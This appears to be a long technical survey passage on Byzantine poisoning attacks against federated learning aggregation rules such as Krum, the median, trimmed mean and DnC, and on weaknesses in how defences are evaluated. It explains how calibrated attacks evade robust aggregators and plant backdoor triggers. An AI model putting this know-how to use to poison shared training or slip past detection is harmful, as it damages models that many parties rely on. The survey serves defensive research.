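In the simple attacks, the experimenter fixes the noise level or the multiplier in advance. A calibrated attack can stay among the honest messages as they shrink or spread out during training. Two calibrated attacks from 2019 refine the simple ones. In *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), the attacker sends the honest mean with every coordinate shifted by a small multiple of the honest standard deviation. In *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019), the attacker sends a negative multiple of the honest mean, which the paper calls inner-product manipulation.

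Both attacks have the same form. Every Byzantine participant sends the honest mean $\bar V$ plus a direction $p$ multiplied by a number $\lambda$:

$$B = \bar V + \lambda\,p .$$

| Attack | Direction $p$ | Scale $\lambda$ | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough | the honest standard deviation $s_k$ in each coordinate $k$ | $z$ | $\bar V_k + z\,s_k$ |
| Inner-product manipulation | $-\bar V$ | $1+\varepsilon$ | $-\varepsilon\,\bar V$ |

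A Little Is Enough adds a non-random bias instead of random noise, and scales it in each coordinate to the spread of the honest participants' messages. Inner-product manipulation is an inverse attack that reverses the mean of the honest messages instead of the attacker's own message.

Neither attack strictly requires an omniscient attacker. If all participants have similar data, the Byzantine ones can estimate the honest mean and spread from the messages they would have sent if they were honest. Baruch and colleagues present this as a main advantage of their attack. However, one reviewer noted in the paper's published reviews (NeurIPS, 2019) that it is unclear from the experiments whether the attackers had only their own data.

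### How a nearby message can reverse progress

Let $D$ again be the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true gradient $g$. Suppose that $\lVert g \rVert = 0.3D$, which is plausible late in training. Then $-g$ lies only $0.6D$ from $g$, while a typical honest gradient lies $D$ from it. A filter that measures distance from the centre is therefore more likely to reject the honest gradient than $-g$.

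Guarantees that only limit distance allow this. Even with the lowest possible $\kappa$ in the running example, 0.75, $(f,\kappa)$-robustness permits an error of $\sqrt{0.75}\,D \approx 0.87D$, nearly three times the length of this gradient. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie and colleagues therefore propose a condition on direction:

$$\langle g,\ \mathbb{E}F \rangle \ge 0 .$$

They do not dispute the earlier theorems. Blanchard and colleagues' $(\alpha,f)$-resilience already contains a stricter condition on direction, but their proof for Krum does not apply near a minimum. A server that always outputs zero meets the new condition, even though it learns nothing.

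A Little Is Enough shifts every coordinate of the message instead of aiming against the gradient. A shift of one standard deviation in every coordinate has length $D$, so the message is no farther from the centre than an honest one. But the shift always has the same sign, so it builds up like the drift from biased noise. A weight moves the wrong way when what remains of the shift after aggregation outweighs the gradient.

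### Why the rankings reverse

The best-known test of A Little Is Enough used CIFAR-10 and 51 participants, about 20% of them Byzantine, with a shift of one standard deviation. Baruch and colleagues report that accuracy dropped by 28% with plain averaging, 45% with the trimmed mean, 52% with Bulyan and 66% with Krum. These must be relative losses, because the network reached only 59.6% without an attack and could not have lost 66 percentage points. The table converts them into accuracies. Its second column estimates how far the attack moves each rule's output, measured in standard deviations of the honest values, assuming that those values are normally distributed and ten participants are Byzantine.

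| Rule | Estimated shift of the output | Reported relative loss | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5 | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 0.8 | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 1.0 | 66% | 20% |

The mean dilutes the shift, because ten of 51 messages carry it. The trimmed mean in this experiment averages the 31 values nearest to the median in each coordinate. The shifted values are close enough to be among them, so their share rises to about a third. (Removing the ten highest and ten lowest values instead would leave a shift of about 0.3.)

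Both of Bulyan's steps concentrate the attack. If all ten Byzantine messages pass the first step, they make up 32% of the 31 selected messages. The second step then averages, in each coordinate, only the 11 values closest to the median, which the attack has already shifted.

Krum outputs a single message, so if it selects a Byzantine one, its output has the full shift. It probably selected a Byzantine message in almost every round. In a control experiment, every participant shifted its parameters by one standard deviation and the server averaged them. Accuracy fell to 20.9%, almost exactly the figure implied for Krum.

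The running example shows why Krum prefers the shifted message. Each of the six identical Byzantine messages has five others at distance zero, and its seven nearest honest messages each lie at a squared distance of about $(1+z^2)D^2$. An honest message with honest neighbours has a score of $24D^2$. Krum therefore selects a Byzantine message when

$$7\,(1+z^2) < 24, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad z < 1.56 .$$

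This limit does not depend on the length of the true gradient, unlike the limits for reversed or almost-zero gradients. The attack starts from the honest mean, so it works both early and late in training. The limit is approximate because real errors are correlated. On MNIST, with 12 of 51 participants Byzantine, the same calculation gives a limit of 1.36 standard deviations, but Baruch and colleagues report that Krum selected messages shifted by 1.5.

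Random replacement ranks the mean and Krum in the opposite order because it tests sensitivity to distant messages. The mean includes part of every enormous vector and fails, while Krum discards all of them. When the attack is a small shift, the mean benefits from including part of every message, and Krum is weakened by choosing a single message from the densest group. Baruch and colleagues still do not recommend the mean, because one Byzantine participant could defeat it by sending a large vector while the others sent small shifts.

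The same kind of attack can also leave accuracy almost intact, so a test that measures only overall accuracy would miss it. In a variant with shifts limited to 0.2 standard deviations, the attackers trained the model to assign any image with a bright square in one corner to a chosen class. On MNIST, this worked on every marked image when the defense was the trimmed mean or Krum. Accuracy on ordinary images was about 95% with these defenses, compared with 96.1% without an attack. With plain averaging, the attack worked on only 36.9% of marked images.

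The 2019 evidence was narrow, and the NeurIPS reviewers criticised the small datasets and the lack of any theory of when the attack succeeds. One reviewer also objected to the claim that the attack defeated all existing defences, because the experiments left out DRACO, a method that uses redundant computation to detect wrong gradients without assuming anything about how they are wrong.

### Large multiples defeat the median and small ones defeat Krum

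Xie and colleagues tested inner-product manipulation on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants and repeated each experiment ten times. They started the attack after training had made some progress. The tests of the coordinate-wise median had 12 Byzantine participants, and the tests of Krum had 11.

| Message | Coordinate-wise median | Krum |
|---|---|---|
| −10 × honest mean | failed | withstood the attack |
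| −1 × honest mean | not tested | failed |
| −0.5 × honest mean | not tested | failed |
| −0.1 × honest mean | failed | failed |
| 0 | stopped making progress | not tested |
| 10 × honest mean | withstood the attack | not tested |

Large negative multiples put every Byzantine value on the wrong side of the honest ones, which shifts the median as described for reversed messages. With 12 of 25 participants Byzantine, the median becomes the most extreme honest value on that side. Xie and colleagues prove that the median's expected value has the wrong sign if the gradient in each coordinate is smaller than about $0.29s$. For normally distributed noise, the limit rises to about $1.67s$.

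The median also failed at a multiple of −0.1, so the attack does not need to be large with this many Byzantine participants. If at least one honest value lies on each side of the 12 identical Byzantine values, the median of all 25 is the Byzantine value. When the Byzantine participants send zeros, the median therefore changes a weight only if all 13 honest values have the same sign. This probably explains why training stopped, though Xie and colleagues suggest added variance as a cause.

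For Krum, the attack has to keep the Byzantine messages close to the honest ones. In the running example, Krum selects the message $-\varepsilon\,\bar V$ roughly when

$$\lVert g \rVert < \frac{1.56\,D}{1+\varepsilon} .$$

With 11 of 25 participants Byzantine, the constant rises to about 3.3. A multiple of −1 then works whenever the gradient is shorter than about $1.7D$, but a multiple of −10 works only below $0.3D$. Sharing one vector helps the attack because six identical copies are at zero distance from one another, which lowers their Krum scores. When participants instead reverse their own gradients without scaling them, Krum is not clearly more likely to select from either group.

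The theorem for Krum requires more than 20 honest participants for a multiple of −1 and more than 884 for a multiple of −0.1, but the experiment had only 14. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so Krum is vulnerable in practice in more cases than the theorem covers.

These results also explain why earlier tests missed the problem. Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against a reversed gradient scaled to a large length, which Krum easily rejects. Yin and colleagues tested the median with participants that trained on wrong labels. According to Xie and colleagues, such training probably produces values on both sides of the honest ones, and these move the median less than values on one side would.

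### Searching for the most damaging message

Optimisation-based attacks choose the message that does the most harm to a given rule. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* measures harm by how far the attack pushes the new model against the direction in which it would otherwise have moved. Let $w$ be the model that the server would obtain without an attack, $w'$ the model it obtains with one, and $\delta$ a vector of $+1$s and $-1$s that records whether each parameter would have risen or fallen. The attacker tries to maximise

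$$\delta^{\top}(w - w') .$$

Against the trimmed mean and the median, the attacker does best by placing every Byzantine value beyond the honest values, in the direction opposite to the parameter's normal movement. The omniscient attack of 2018 did nearly the same with far larger values. Against Krum, the attacker looks for the largest step in the wrong direction that Krum will still select.

The paper tested these attacks alongside random values that matched the honest mean and spread. With a neural network on MNIST and 20 of 100 participants Byzantine, the test errors were:

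| Rule | No attack | Matched random values | Optimised, attacker knows only its own participants | Optimised, attacker knows all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 6% | 6% | 28% | 32% |

Both kinds of message lie near the honest ones, so the difference comes mainly from direction. Knowing the other participants' models helped the attacker little against Krum and more against the trimmed mean.

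*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) uses the form $\bar V + \lambda p$ for a wider family of attacks. The attacker fixes a direction $p$ and searches for the scale $\lambda$ that does the most harm. An attacker that knows the aggregation rule can tailor the scale to it. Otherwise, it can use one of two general limits. In the Min-Max attack, the Byzantine message may be no farther from any honest message than the two most distant honest messages are from each other. In Min-Sum, the sum of its squared distances to the honest messages may not exceed the largest such sum for an honest message.

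The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, where 10 of the 50 participants were Byzantine and participants held similar data. The attacker knew the honest gradients. Losses here are in percentage points, and the "2020 attack" is the optimised attack described above.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | A Little Is Enough | 2020 attack | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
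| Krum | 53.5% | 9.9 | 21.8 | 17.4 | 30.1 | 43.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 20.5 | 12.6 | 27.8 | 30.8 | 36.8 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 33.8 | 12.3 | 35.5 | 44.5 | 45.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 22.8 | 15.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 | 45.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 65.5% | 20.7 | 12.9 | 34.7 | 39.6 | 40.9 |

Krum lost less accuracy than the other rules under A Little Is Enough, although it had done worst in the 2019 experiment. On a dataset of shopping records, the attack raised Krum's accuracy by 15.8 points. The size of the shift probably explains why Krum's results differ between the experiments. Baruch and colleagues' formula for the largest shift that should escape the trimmed mean gives about 0.47 standard deviations when 10 of 50 participants are malicious, but their own CIFAR-10 experiment used twice that.

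A shift of half a standard deviation can help Krum. Normally, Krum outputs one participant's gradient, with an error of about one standard deviation in each coordinate. The Byzantine message is an average of many gradients plus half a standard deviation, so it is biased but more accurate in any single round. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr instead attribute the improvement to a regularising effect of the small noise. Under either explanation, the 2019 ranking applies to a particular shift and can change with a different setting of the same attack.

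Direction also matters. A shift proportional to the honest standard deviation lowered Multi-Krum's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 36.8 points, while a shift directly against the honest mean lowered it by 14.2. With Krum on MNIST, the shift against the mean raised accuracy by 4.7 points, whereas one that used only the signs of the mean lowered it by 24.1. An experimenter who tries only one direction may therefore pick one that the rule happens to resist.

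The tailored attack on the trimmed mean also did less damage when the server used only 10 of the 50 participants in each round, lowering accuracy by 14.0 points instead of 45.8. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute this to some rounds including very few Byzantine participants.

### Defences that answered these attacks

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* also proposes a defence. The server computes the aggregate with and without each message, compares the two models on a validation dataset, and removes the messages that seem harmful. This defence worked against some of the optimised attacks, but not against those designed for Krum.

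Shejwalkar and Houmansadr then defeated a version of this defense with a crude attack, in which Byzantine participants add an enormous vector to the honest mean. A robust rule ignores such a message, so removing it barely changes the aggregate, and the message need not score worse than an honest one. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 66.8% to about 10%. A drop this large suggests that the server averaged the remaining messages. The original proposal applies a robust rule to them, which should have limited the damage.

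Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own defence, divide-and-conquer (DnC), detects coordination instead of distance. On a random subset of the coordinates, the server finds the direction in which the messages vary most and removes the messages farthest out along it. This exposes a small shift made in every coordinate. In a model with 118,000 parameters, a shift of one standard deviation per coordinate adds up to about 343 standard deviations along the direction of the shift, if honest errors are independent. The total distance does not reveal this, because honest messages are equally far from the centre, but in many different directions.

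When participants held similar data, DnC lost at most 6.1 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, while every earlier rule lost at least 36.8 under its worst attack. The most damaging attack on DnC was an adaptive one designed against it. But DnC relies on honest participants' updates having no strong common direction of their own, and heterogeneous data can create one.

### Hiding among unusual honest participants

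When participants hold different data, an attacker can do harm using only copies of an honest message. In the mimic attack, all Byzantine participants copy one honest participant. In the running example, seven of the 20 messages are then identical, so the model learns too much from that participant's data and too little from everyone else's. A filter that examines each message separately cannot detect the attack, because every copy matches an honest message.

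Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, base their STRIKE attack on the shape of the whole honest group. They observed that with heterogeneous data, many honest gradients form a dense cluster away from the honest average, while the rest are scattered on the other side of that average. STRIKE places the Byzantine messages in or near the cluster, as far from the honest average as the cluster's width allows.

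The definition of robustness shows why this is hard to prevent. The output of an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule must be close, relative to the messages' spread, to the average of *any* $n-f$ messages that might be the honest ones. In the running example, eight clustered honest messages and six Byzantine ones form a tight group of 14. The server can't tell that this group isn't the honest one, so a rule with a small $\kappa$ has to output a value near its average. The six honest participants outside the cluster then have little influence on the output, though their data may be the most important for training the model.

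The next table compares accuracy under STRIKE with accuracy under the most damaging of six earlier attacks, all with heterogeneous data. The six include A Little Is Enough, inner-product manipulation, Min-Max, Min-Sum and mimic. ImageNet-12 is a subset of the ImageNet photographs, and FEMNIST contains handwritten characters.

| Rule | CIFAR-10: earlier → STRIKE | ImageNet-12: earlier → STRIKE | FEMNIST: earlier → STRIKE |
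|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 47.6% → 42.9% | 52.7% → 27.2% | 62.1% → 22.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 49.2% → 48.3% | 51.4% → 43.0% | 58.4% → 55.2% |
| Geometric median | 53.6% → 52.9% | 59.7% → 43.3% | 66.2% → 39.4% |
| Centred clipping | 51.0% → 50.7% | 11.4% → 8.3% | 72.1% → 18.9% |
| DnC | 60.8% → 59.2% | 59.8% → 53.4% | 75.4% → 17.6% |

DnC's fall on FEMNIST is the most striking result, because it had been the strongest of these rules there against several of the calibrated attacks. STRIKE adds little on CIFAR-10, where some of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Liu and colleagues think the honest gradients are less skewed on that dataset, and they acknowledge that the attack may have limited effect when data are similar.

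Of the earlier attacks, bit-flipping, a plain sign reversal, did the most damage to DnC on ImageNet-12. It cut accuracy to 59.8%, while the five more elaborate attacks left it above 66%. A calibrated attack is therefore not always stronger than a simple one, especially when it was designed against other rules.

Nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM), a defence designed for heterogeneous data, replaces each message with an average of those closest to it before the server applies a robust rule. It seems to have made results worse against STRIKE. On ImageNet-12, adding NNM lowered accuracy from 53.4% to 38.9% for DnC and from 43.0% to 39.6% for the median. The averaging probably draws messages towards the dense cluster where the attackers hide.

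### Defences and attacks in 2025 and 2026

FoundationFL, a more recent defence, is meant to strengthen old aggregation rules instead of replacing them. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) propose it in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, arguing that newer rules either remain vulnerable to sophisticated attacks or require a clean dataset that servers rarely have. The server finds the message farthest from the largest and smallest values across all coordinates, adds several copies of it to the messages received, then applies the trimmed mean or the median. The copies make the set of messages more uniform and reduce the influence of outliers.

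A message shifted in the same direction in every coordinate lies relatively close to one of the two extremes, so the server is unlikely to copy it. Fang and colleagues report that FoundationFL outperformed existing methods in tests with 12 attacks and six datasets, and they prove that it converges under certain assumptions. Their threat model also assumes that the attacker cannot learn the added messages, which is doubtful because these are copies of a message the server received. An attacker that knows every message and the server's rule, as they also assume, could work out which message was copied.

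*PoisonedFL* (2024) criticises earlier attacks, including A Little Is Enough and the optimised ones, for coordinating participants within a round but not from one round to the next. In *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (2026), Zhao, Shi and colleagues propose an attack that stays within the region a defence accepts and moves the model gradually over many rounds. They classify 13 aggregation methods by whether they reject messages outright or reduce their weight, and argue that attackers can exploit the accepted messages in either case.

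Test procedures have begun to include some of this calibration. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (November 2026) uses four attacks: A Little Is Enough, bit-flipping, inner-product manipulation and mimic. For inner-product manipulation, it searches in every round for the scale that moves the server's output farthest from the honest average. This avoids testing Krum only at a scale it easily rejects. But the search measures harm by distance, so it may select a scale that produces a large error in a harmless direction over one that produces a smaller error that reverses the step.

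## How often are defences tested only on simple attacks, and does it mislead?

*On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 papers that propose defences and found that almost 40% of them used only attacks that the review calls naive. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) extended the review and found about the same figure. Whether this misleads readers is harder to establish, since a weakly tested defence may still be good. The best evidence comes from experiments that run simple and strong attacks on the same rule. In these, simple attacks sometimes miss a serious weakness, but strong attacks also miss some that simple ones reveal.

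### What the reviews counted

The 2023 review describes its sample as 50 works from the previous five years, and the 2025 review calls its 50 papers "top-tier". Neither description suggests a random sample, so the percentages may not apply to the whole field. The two samples are the same size and have nearly the same percentages, so they probably overlap heavily. If so, the second review examines the first result more closely but doesn't independently confirm it.

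The 2023 review recorded each paper's training algorithm, datasets, attacks, and method of dividing the data among participants. The 2025 review also recorded the scale of the deployment and the measure of success.

| What the papers did | Share of the 50 papers |
|---|---|
| Tested only naive attacks | about 40% |
| Left out the strongest known attacks | over 95% |
| Relied mainly on MNIST | 30% |
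| Gave all participants similar data | about 50% |
| Used a slow algorithm with one gradient per round | about 40% |
| Tested a setting with very many devices | 24% |
| Measured accuracy for individual participants | 4% |

The naive attacks are random Gaussian values, sign flipping, bit flipping and label flipping. Bit flipping is often another name for sign flipping. In label flipping, a participant changes the labels of its training examples and trains as usual, so the attack alters the data instead of the message. Because the list includes label flipping, the share of papers that used only random-replacement, inverse or additive-noise attacks is probably below 40%.

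The 95% figure sounds worse than it is, because some of the 50 papers were written before the attacks it refers to. Those attacks include the one Shejwalkar and Houmansadr published in 2021, while the review covers five years starting around 2018. Yin and colleagues' 2018 paper on the trimmed mean, which the review lists among those that used only MNIST, appeared before A Little Is Enough.

### What the reviewers' own experiments add

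Khan and colleagues ran their own tests of the trimmed mean because many newer defences build on it. In their 2023 experiments, 20% of the participants used the optimised attack from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. The attackers knew the aggregation rule but saw only their own data.

| Dataset | Trimmed mean, no attack | Trimmed mean, optimised attack |
|---|---|---|
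| MNIST | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| FEMNIST | 82% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 50% |

Elsewhere, the same paper reports a loss below 1% on MNIST, which does not match the two-point loss in these figures. This hardly affects the comparison, since the losses on the other datasets are 17 and 32 points.

Every row of the table uses the same strong attack, so the differences between rows show the effect of the dataset. Replacing a simple attack with a strong one would therefore not have been enough, because a paper that ran this attack on MNIST alone would still have concluded that the trimmed mean works well.

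The 2025 review also tested FLDetector, a defence that predicts each participant's next update from its earlier behaviour and removes participants whose updates do not match the prediction. Under an attack designed against it, FLDetector missed every malicious participant on FEMNIST, with both training algorithms and at every share of malicious participants from 5% to 20%.

The tailored attack may not explain FLDetector's failure on FEMNIST, because the dataset alone seems to have been enough to cause it. In a separate test that used slightly altered features or labels instead of the tailored attack, FLDetector again missed every attacker on FEMNIST but found all of them on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The MNIST results are better evidence that the tailored attack mattered, since it raised the share of attackers that FLDetector missed from zero to between 80% and 100%. When participants sent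 single gradients, FLDetector also removed 39% to 48% of the honest participants.

Neither result measures how much testing only on simple attacks can mislead. The 2025 review's section on naive attacks tests the trimmed mean against the optimised attack of 2019 and the 2021 attack of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, but not against a naive attack. On Fashion-MNIST with very heterogeneous data, accuracy fell from 86% to 59% under the older attack and to 51% under the newer one, so the choice between two strong attacks changed the result by eight points. Khan and colleagues rely on earlier papers for the claim that naive attacks are weak.

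### Simple and strong attacks on the same rules

The 2023 experimental study by Li, Ngai and Voigt comes closest to a direct test because it varies only the attack. Five of the 20 participants were Byzantine. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 when participants had similar data and sent one gradient per round. In the inverse attack, each Byzantine participant sends its own gradient times −1. In inner-product manipulation, it sends −0.5 times the mean of the honest participants' gradients.

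| Rule | No attack | Inverse | Additive noise | Inner-product manipulation | A Little Is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 82.4% | 57.6% | 10.0% | 81.2% | 10.0% |
| Krum | 67.5% | 65.2% | 60.3% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Geometric median | 63.3% | 65.3% | 22.6% | 59.4% | 26.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 78.8% | 68.8% | 10.0% | 44.4% | 10.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.1% | 68.5% | 16.3% | 51.3% | 10.0% |
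| Centred clipping | 82.2% | 15.8% | 10.0% | 81.2% | 38.8% |
| Clustering | 81.8% | 61.9% | 10.0% | 79.6% | 77.5% |
| Clipped clustering | 81.6% | 77.9% | 73.9% | 80.3% | 10.0% |

Testing only the inverse attack would have shown moderate losses or none for every rule except centred clipping. Even the undefended mean kept 57.6%. These results would have been badly misleading, because most of these rules collapse under the A Little Is Enough attack.

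Adding noise as a second simple attack removes much of the false confidence, because it ruined or badly damaged six of the eight rules. Only Krum and clipped clustering passed both simple tests, and those passes were misleading, since A Little Is Enough reduced both rules to guessing. Plain clustering compares only the directions of messages, so it kept 77.5% accuracy under A Little Is Enough but failed when the noise made the messages long.

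The ranking of the attacks changed when participants sent updates from 50 local steps. Under A Little Is Enough, all the rules reached between 75.4% and 78.5%, and Krum did better than it did without an attack. The simpler inverse attack was the harder test, reducing the mean, the geometric median, centred clipping and clustering to 10.0%.

In this inverse attack, the Byzantine participants reversed the gradient at each of the 50 local steps, so each step started from a worse model than the one before. Reversing only the finished update would have left the mean with half its normal progress. The collapse suggests that the 50 reversed steps produced updates much longer than the honest ones.

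Heterogeneous data can also remove the advantage of testing with a strong attack. When Li, Ngai and Voigt divided CIFAR-10 very unevenly and participants sent single gradients, the trimmed mean reached 81.0% accuracy without an attack and 10.0% under every attack they tried, so the inverse attack alone would have exposed the failure. Krum reached only 10.0% even without an attack, so testing it with attacks could reveal nothing more.

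Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues ran a similar comparison in decentralised learning, using MNIST and similar data. These are the average accuracies of honest participants that had two Byzantine participants among their eight neighbours:

| Rule | No attack | Additive noise | Inverse | Inner-product manipulation, −0.5 | A Little Is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 93.8% | 95.6% | 94.3% | 10.2% | 96.1% |
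| Multi-Krum | 94.4% | 92.0% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 95.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 94.9% | 93.0% | 92.9% | 89.2% | 92.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 95.4% | 10.9% | 92.0% | 94.1% | 95.8% |

Krum passed the simple tests and A Little Is Enough but failed completely under inner-product manipulation. Even participants with only one Byzantine neighbour reached just 11.6% accuracy. With a central server, Krum reached 96.1% under the same attack.

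The starting models may explain the difference. If participants in the decentralised network began from different random weights, the average of the honest models would be small. Multiplying it by −0.5 would give an almost-zero vector, which Krum tends to select when honest messages lie far apart. With a central server, everyone starts the round from the same model, and the reversed average lies far from the honest models. Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues say only that the attack's size does not stand out.

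The trimmed mean has the opposite weakness, probably because of a setting error. Of the attacks in this table, only the noise attack exposes it. The experimenters set the trimming fraction to 0.1, which removes two values at each end when a server receives 20 messages. With eight neighbours, it would remove 0.8 of a value at each end. If the software rounds this down to zero, the trimmed mean becomes the ordinary mean. The trimmed mean and the ordinary mean did have the same accuracy under the noise attack, 10.9%.

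Al-Masri's 2026 experiment on CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous data also found rules with opposite weaknesses. Multi-Krum did well under random replacement and badly under A Little Is Enough. The trimmed mean was no better than guessing under random replacement but reached 59.0% accuracy under A Little Is Enough. For the geometric median, the inverse attack was as informative as A Little Is Enough. Accuracy was 60.2% under the inverse attack and 60.9% under A Little Is Enough, compared with 72.6% under random replacement.

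Al-Masri concludes that only FedTether is among the best methods under all three attacks. The comparison with older rules is useful, but none of the three attacks was designed against FedTether. Under the A Little Is Enough attack, FedTether also scored barely above the undefended mean, at 68.5% compared with 68.1%.

### Other reasons a defence can look robust

Even a strong attack can fail to expose a weakness when the dataset is easy. In the single-gradient experiments of Li, Ngai and Voigt, every rule kept an accuracy between 96.0% and 97.0% on MNIST under A Little Is Enough. They explain that the spread of the honest messages, which sets the size of the attack, is smaller for their MNIST network than for their CIFAR-10 network. Larger batches had a similar effect on CIFAR-10 because they reduce the same spread.

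MNIST is robust only under some combinations of attack and aggregation rule, although Khan and colleagues call it "intrinsically robust". Inner-product manipulation with a multiple of −0.5 lowered the geometric median's accuracy on MNIST from 96.0% to 77.1%. The optimised attack of 2019 also defeated Krum on MNIST. A defence's failure on MNIST is therefore more informative than its success, which may be due more to the dataset than to the defence.

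The same problem affects defences that repair a model after an attack. FedRecover rebuilds the model from stored updates once the server has identified the attackers. The paper that introduced it relied heavily on MNIST. In the 2025 review, FedRecover restored accuracy on MNIST from 80% to 91%, almost the original 92%, but accuracy on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 remained 11 and 19 points below the original.

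How experimenters divide the data also matters, even when they call the result heterogeneous. One common method, used by Parsa and colleagues, groups participants by class, but participants in the same group still have very similar data. Another method randomly draws the amount of each class that a participant receives from a Dirichlet distribution, so participants differ in both the amount and the kind of data.

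Khan and colleagues compared the two methods of dividing the data on Fashion-MNIST, using the trimmed mean and the optimised attack. At the most uneven setting of each method, the attack lowered accuracy from 84% to 75% with groups and from 86% to 59% with the Dirichlet method. The two scales of unevenness do not match exactly, so part of the difference may come from the settings. Still, the accuracies without an attack were almost equal, and a reader could not have guessed from them that the attack would lower accuracy three times as much with the Dirichlet method.

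The training algorithm can make a test overstate or understate the harm an attack does. In the FedRecover paper's setting, participants sent one gradient per round for 2,000 rounds, and the optimised attack lowered MNIST accuracy from 96% to 81%. Khan and colleagues used several local steps and carefully chosen settings to reach 98% in 50 rounds, and the attack lowered this only to 96%. They argue that faster training gives the attacker fewer rounds to do damage.

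Li, Ngai and Voigt offer another explanation for a similar result. On CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean scored 10.0% under A Little Is Enough with single gradients and 77.7% with 50 local steps. They infer that local steps reduce the differences between honest updates, which limits the attack. Both explanations may be right. The comparison by Khan and colleagues cannot separate them, because the faster algorithm also had better-tuned settings.

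A slow algorithm makes older rules look worse, but it does not usually make a defence look too good. Khan and colleagues complain that many papers use such algorithms to argue that a new defence is necessary. Conversely, a defence that looks strong with many local steps may fail in a system that sends single gradients.

Overall accuracy can also hide damage. In one test, Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images from every class except one. Under attack, the trimmed mean then had an overall accuracy of 48%, higher than the 43% it reached under attack on the full dataset. But its accuracy averaged across the ten classes was only 27%. Accuracy on the large class was 64.3%, which raised the overall figure above the accuracy on the other nine.

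### Defence papers in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often use broader sets of attacks, although some still test only simple ones. The examples below are not a random sample, so they cannot give a new percentage to compare with the 40%.

*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation*, a 2026 paper on banking and healthcare, follows the older practice. It uses one attack, in which five of 20 participants reverse their updates and double their length, and calls this "a standard, strong robustness test". If all participants had similar updates, however, even the undefended mean would keep 25% of its normal progress, and the attackers would need a multiplier above 3 to reverse it. The proposed defence also trims six values at each end, so it can remove all five Byzantine values in any coordinate.

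In the convergence experiments of *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026), the Byzantine participants send random or reversed gradients. *FedReason* (2026), which uses a large language model to set each participant's weight, reports results for sign flipping and label flipping. Under sign flipping it reached 85.2%, close to the 87.8% without an attack, and it excluded all three attackers from the first round. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum reached only 51% to 57%.

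These attackers were easy to recognise. In one run, the language model's output described three updates as about three times as long as the median, similar to one another and pointing partly against the rest. An attacker that keeps its updates at normal length and close to the honest mean would remove most of those clues. The result shows that the model can interpret obvious evidence, but not that it can find attackers who leave little of it. Label flipping, the simpler attack on the data, also changed the ranking, with the undefended mean keeping 78.9% and Krum only 52.7%.

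Sinha and colleagues assume a strong attacker, but their experiments use little of its power. The Byzantine participants know all the honest models and can collude, yet in the experiments they send only random vectors or the honest mean with one parameter changed. Sending random vectors requires no knowledge of the honest models, and the altered mean always has the same form.

Several other papers from 2026 include calibrated attacks. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, which studies collaboration between hospitals, uses label flipping, sign flipping and random replacement alongside inner-product manipulation and A Little Is Enough. *FUSE* uses seven attacks, including Min-Max and Min-Sum, but also random replacement with a standard deviation of 200, the value Xie and colleagues used in 2018. *SWB-DM* also tests both calibrated and simple attacks.

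A well-known name does not guarantee a demanding setting, though. The table gives the settings in three of these papers:

| Paper | A Little Is Enough: shift from the honest mean | Inner-product manipulation: multiple of the honest mean |
|---|---|---|
| *Byzantine-Robust Muon* | 0.1 standard deviations | −0.1 |
| *FUSE* | about 0.25 standard deviations | −3 |
| *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* | scale $z$ | −0.5 |

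*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), which adapts the Muon training method to Byzantine participants, itself describes the shift of 0.1 as mild. The 2019 experiment on CIFAR-10 used a shift ten times as large. The multiples of the honest mean used in attacks vary by a factor of 30. Krum can fail against small multiples, while large ones do more damage to plain averaging. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* partly compensates by also testing its own attack against the sign of the honest mean, at strengths from 0.1 to 3.

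A calibrated attack can even help the defence when few participants use it. *SWB-DM* found that when one or two of ten participants used A Little Is Enough, the aggregates from both the median and its own rule had smaller errors than with no attack. The errors rose again as more participants joined the attack. *SWB-DM*'s rule had a larger error than the median throughout but produced more accurate models, so comparing rules only by the error of the aggregate could lead to the wrong choice.

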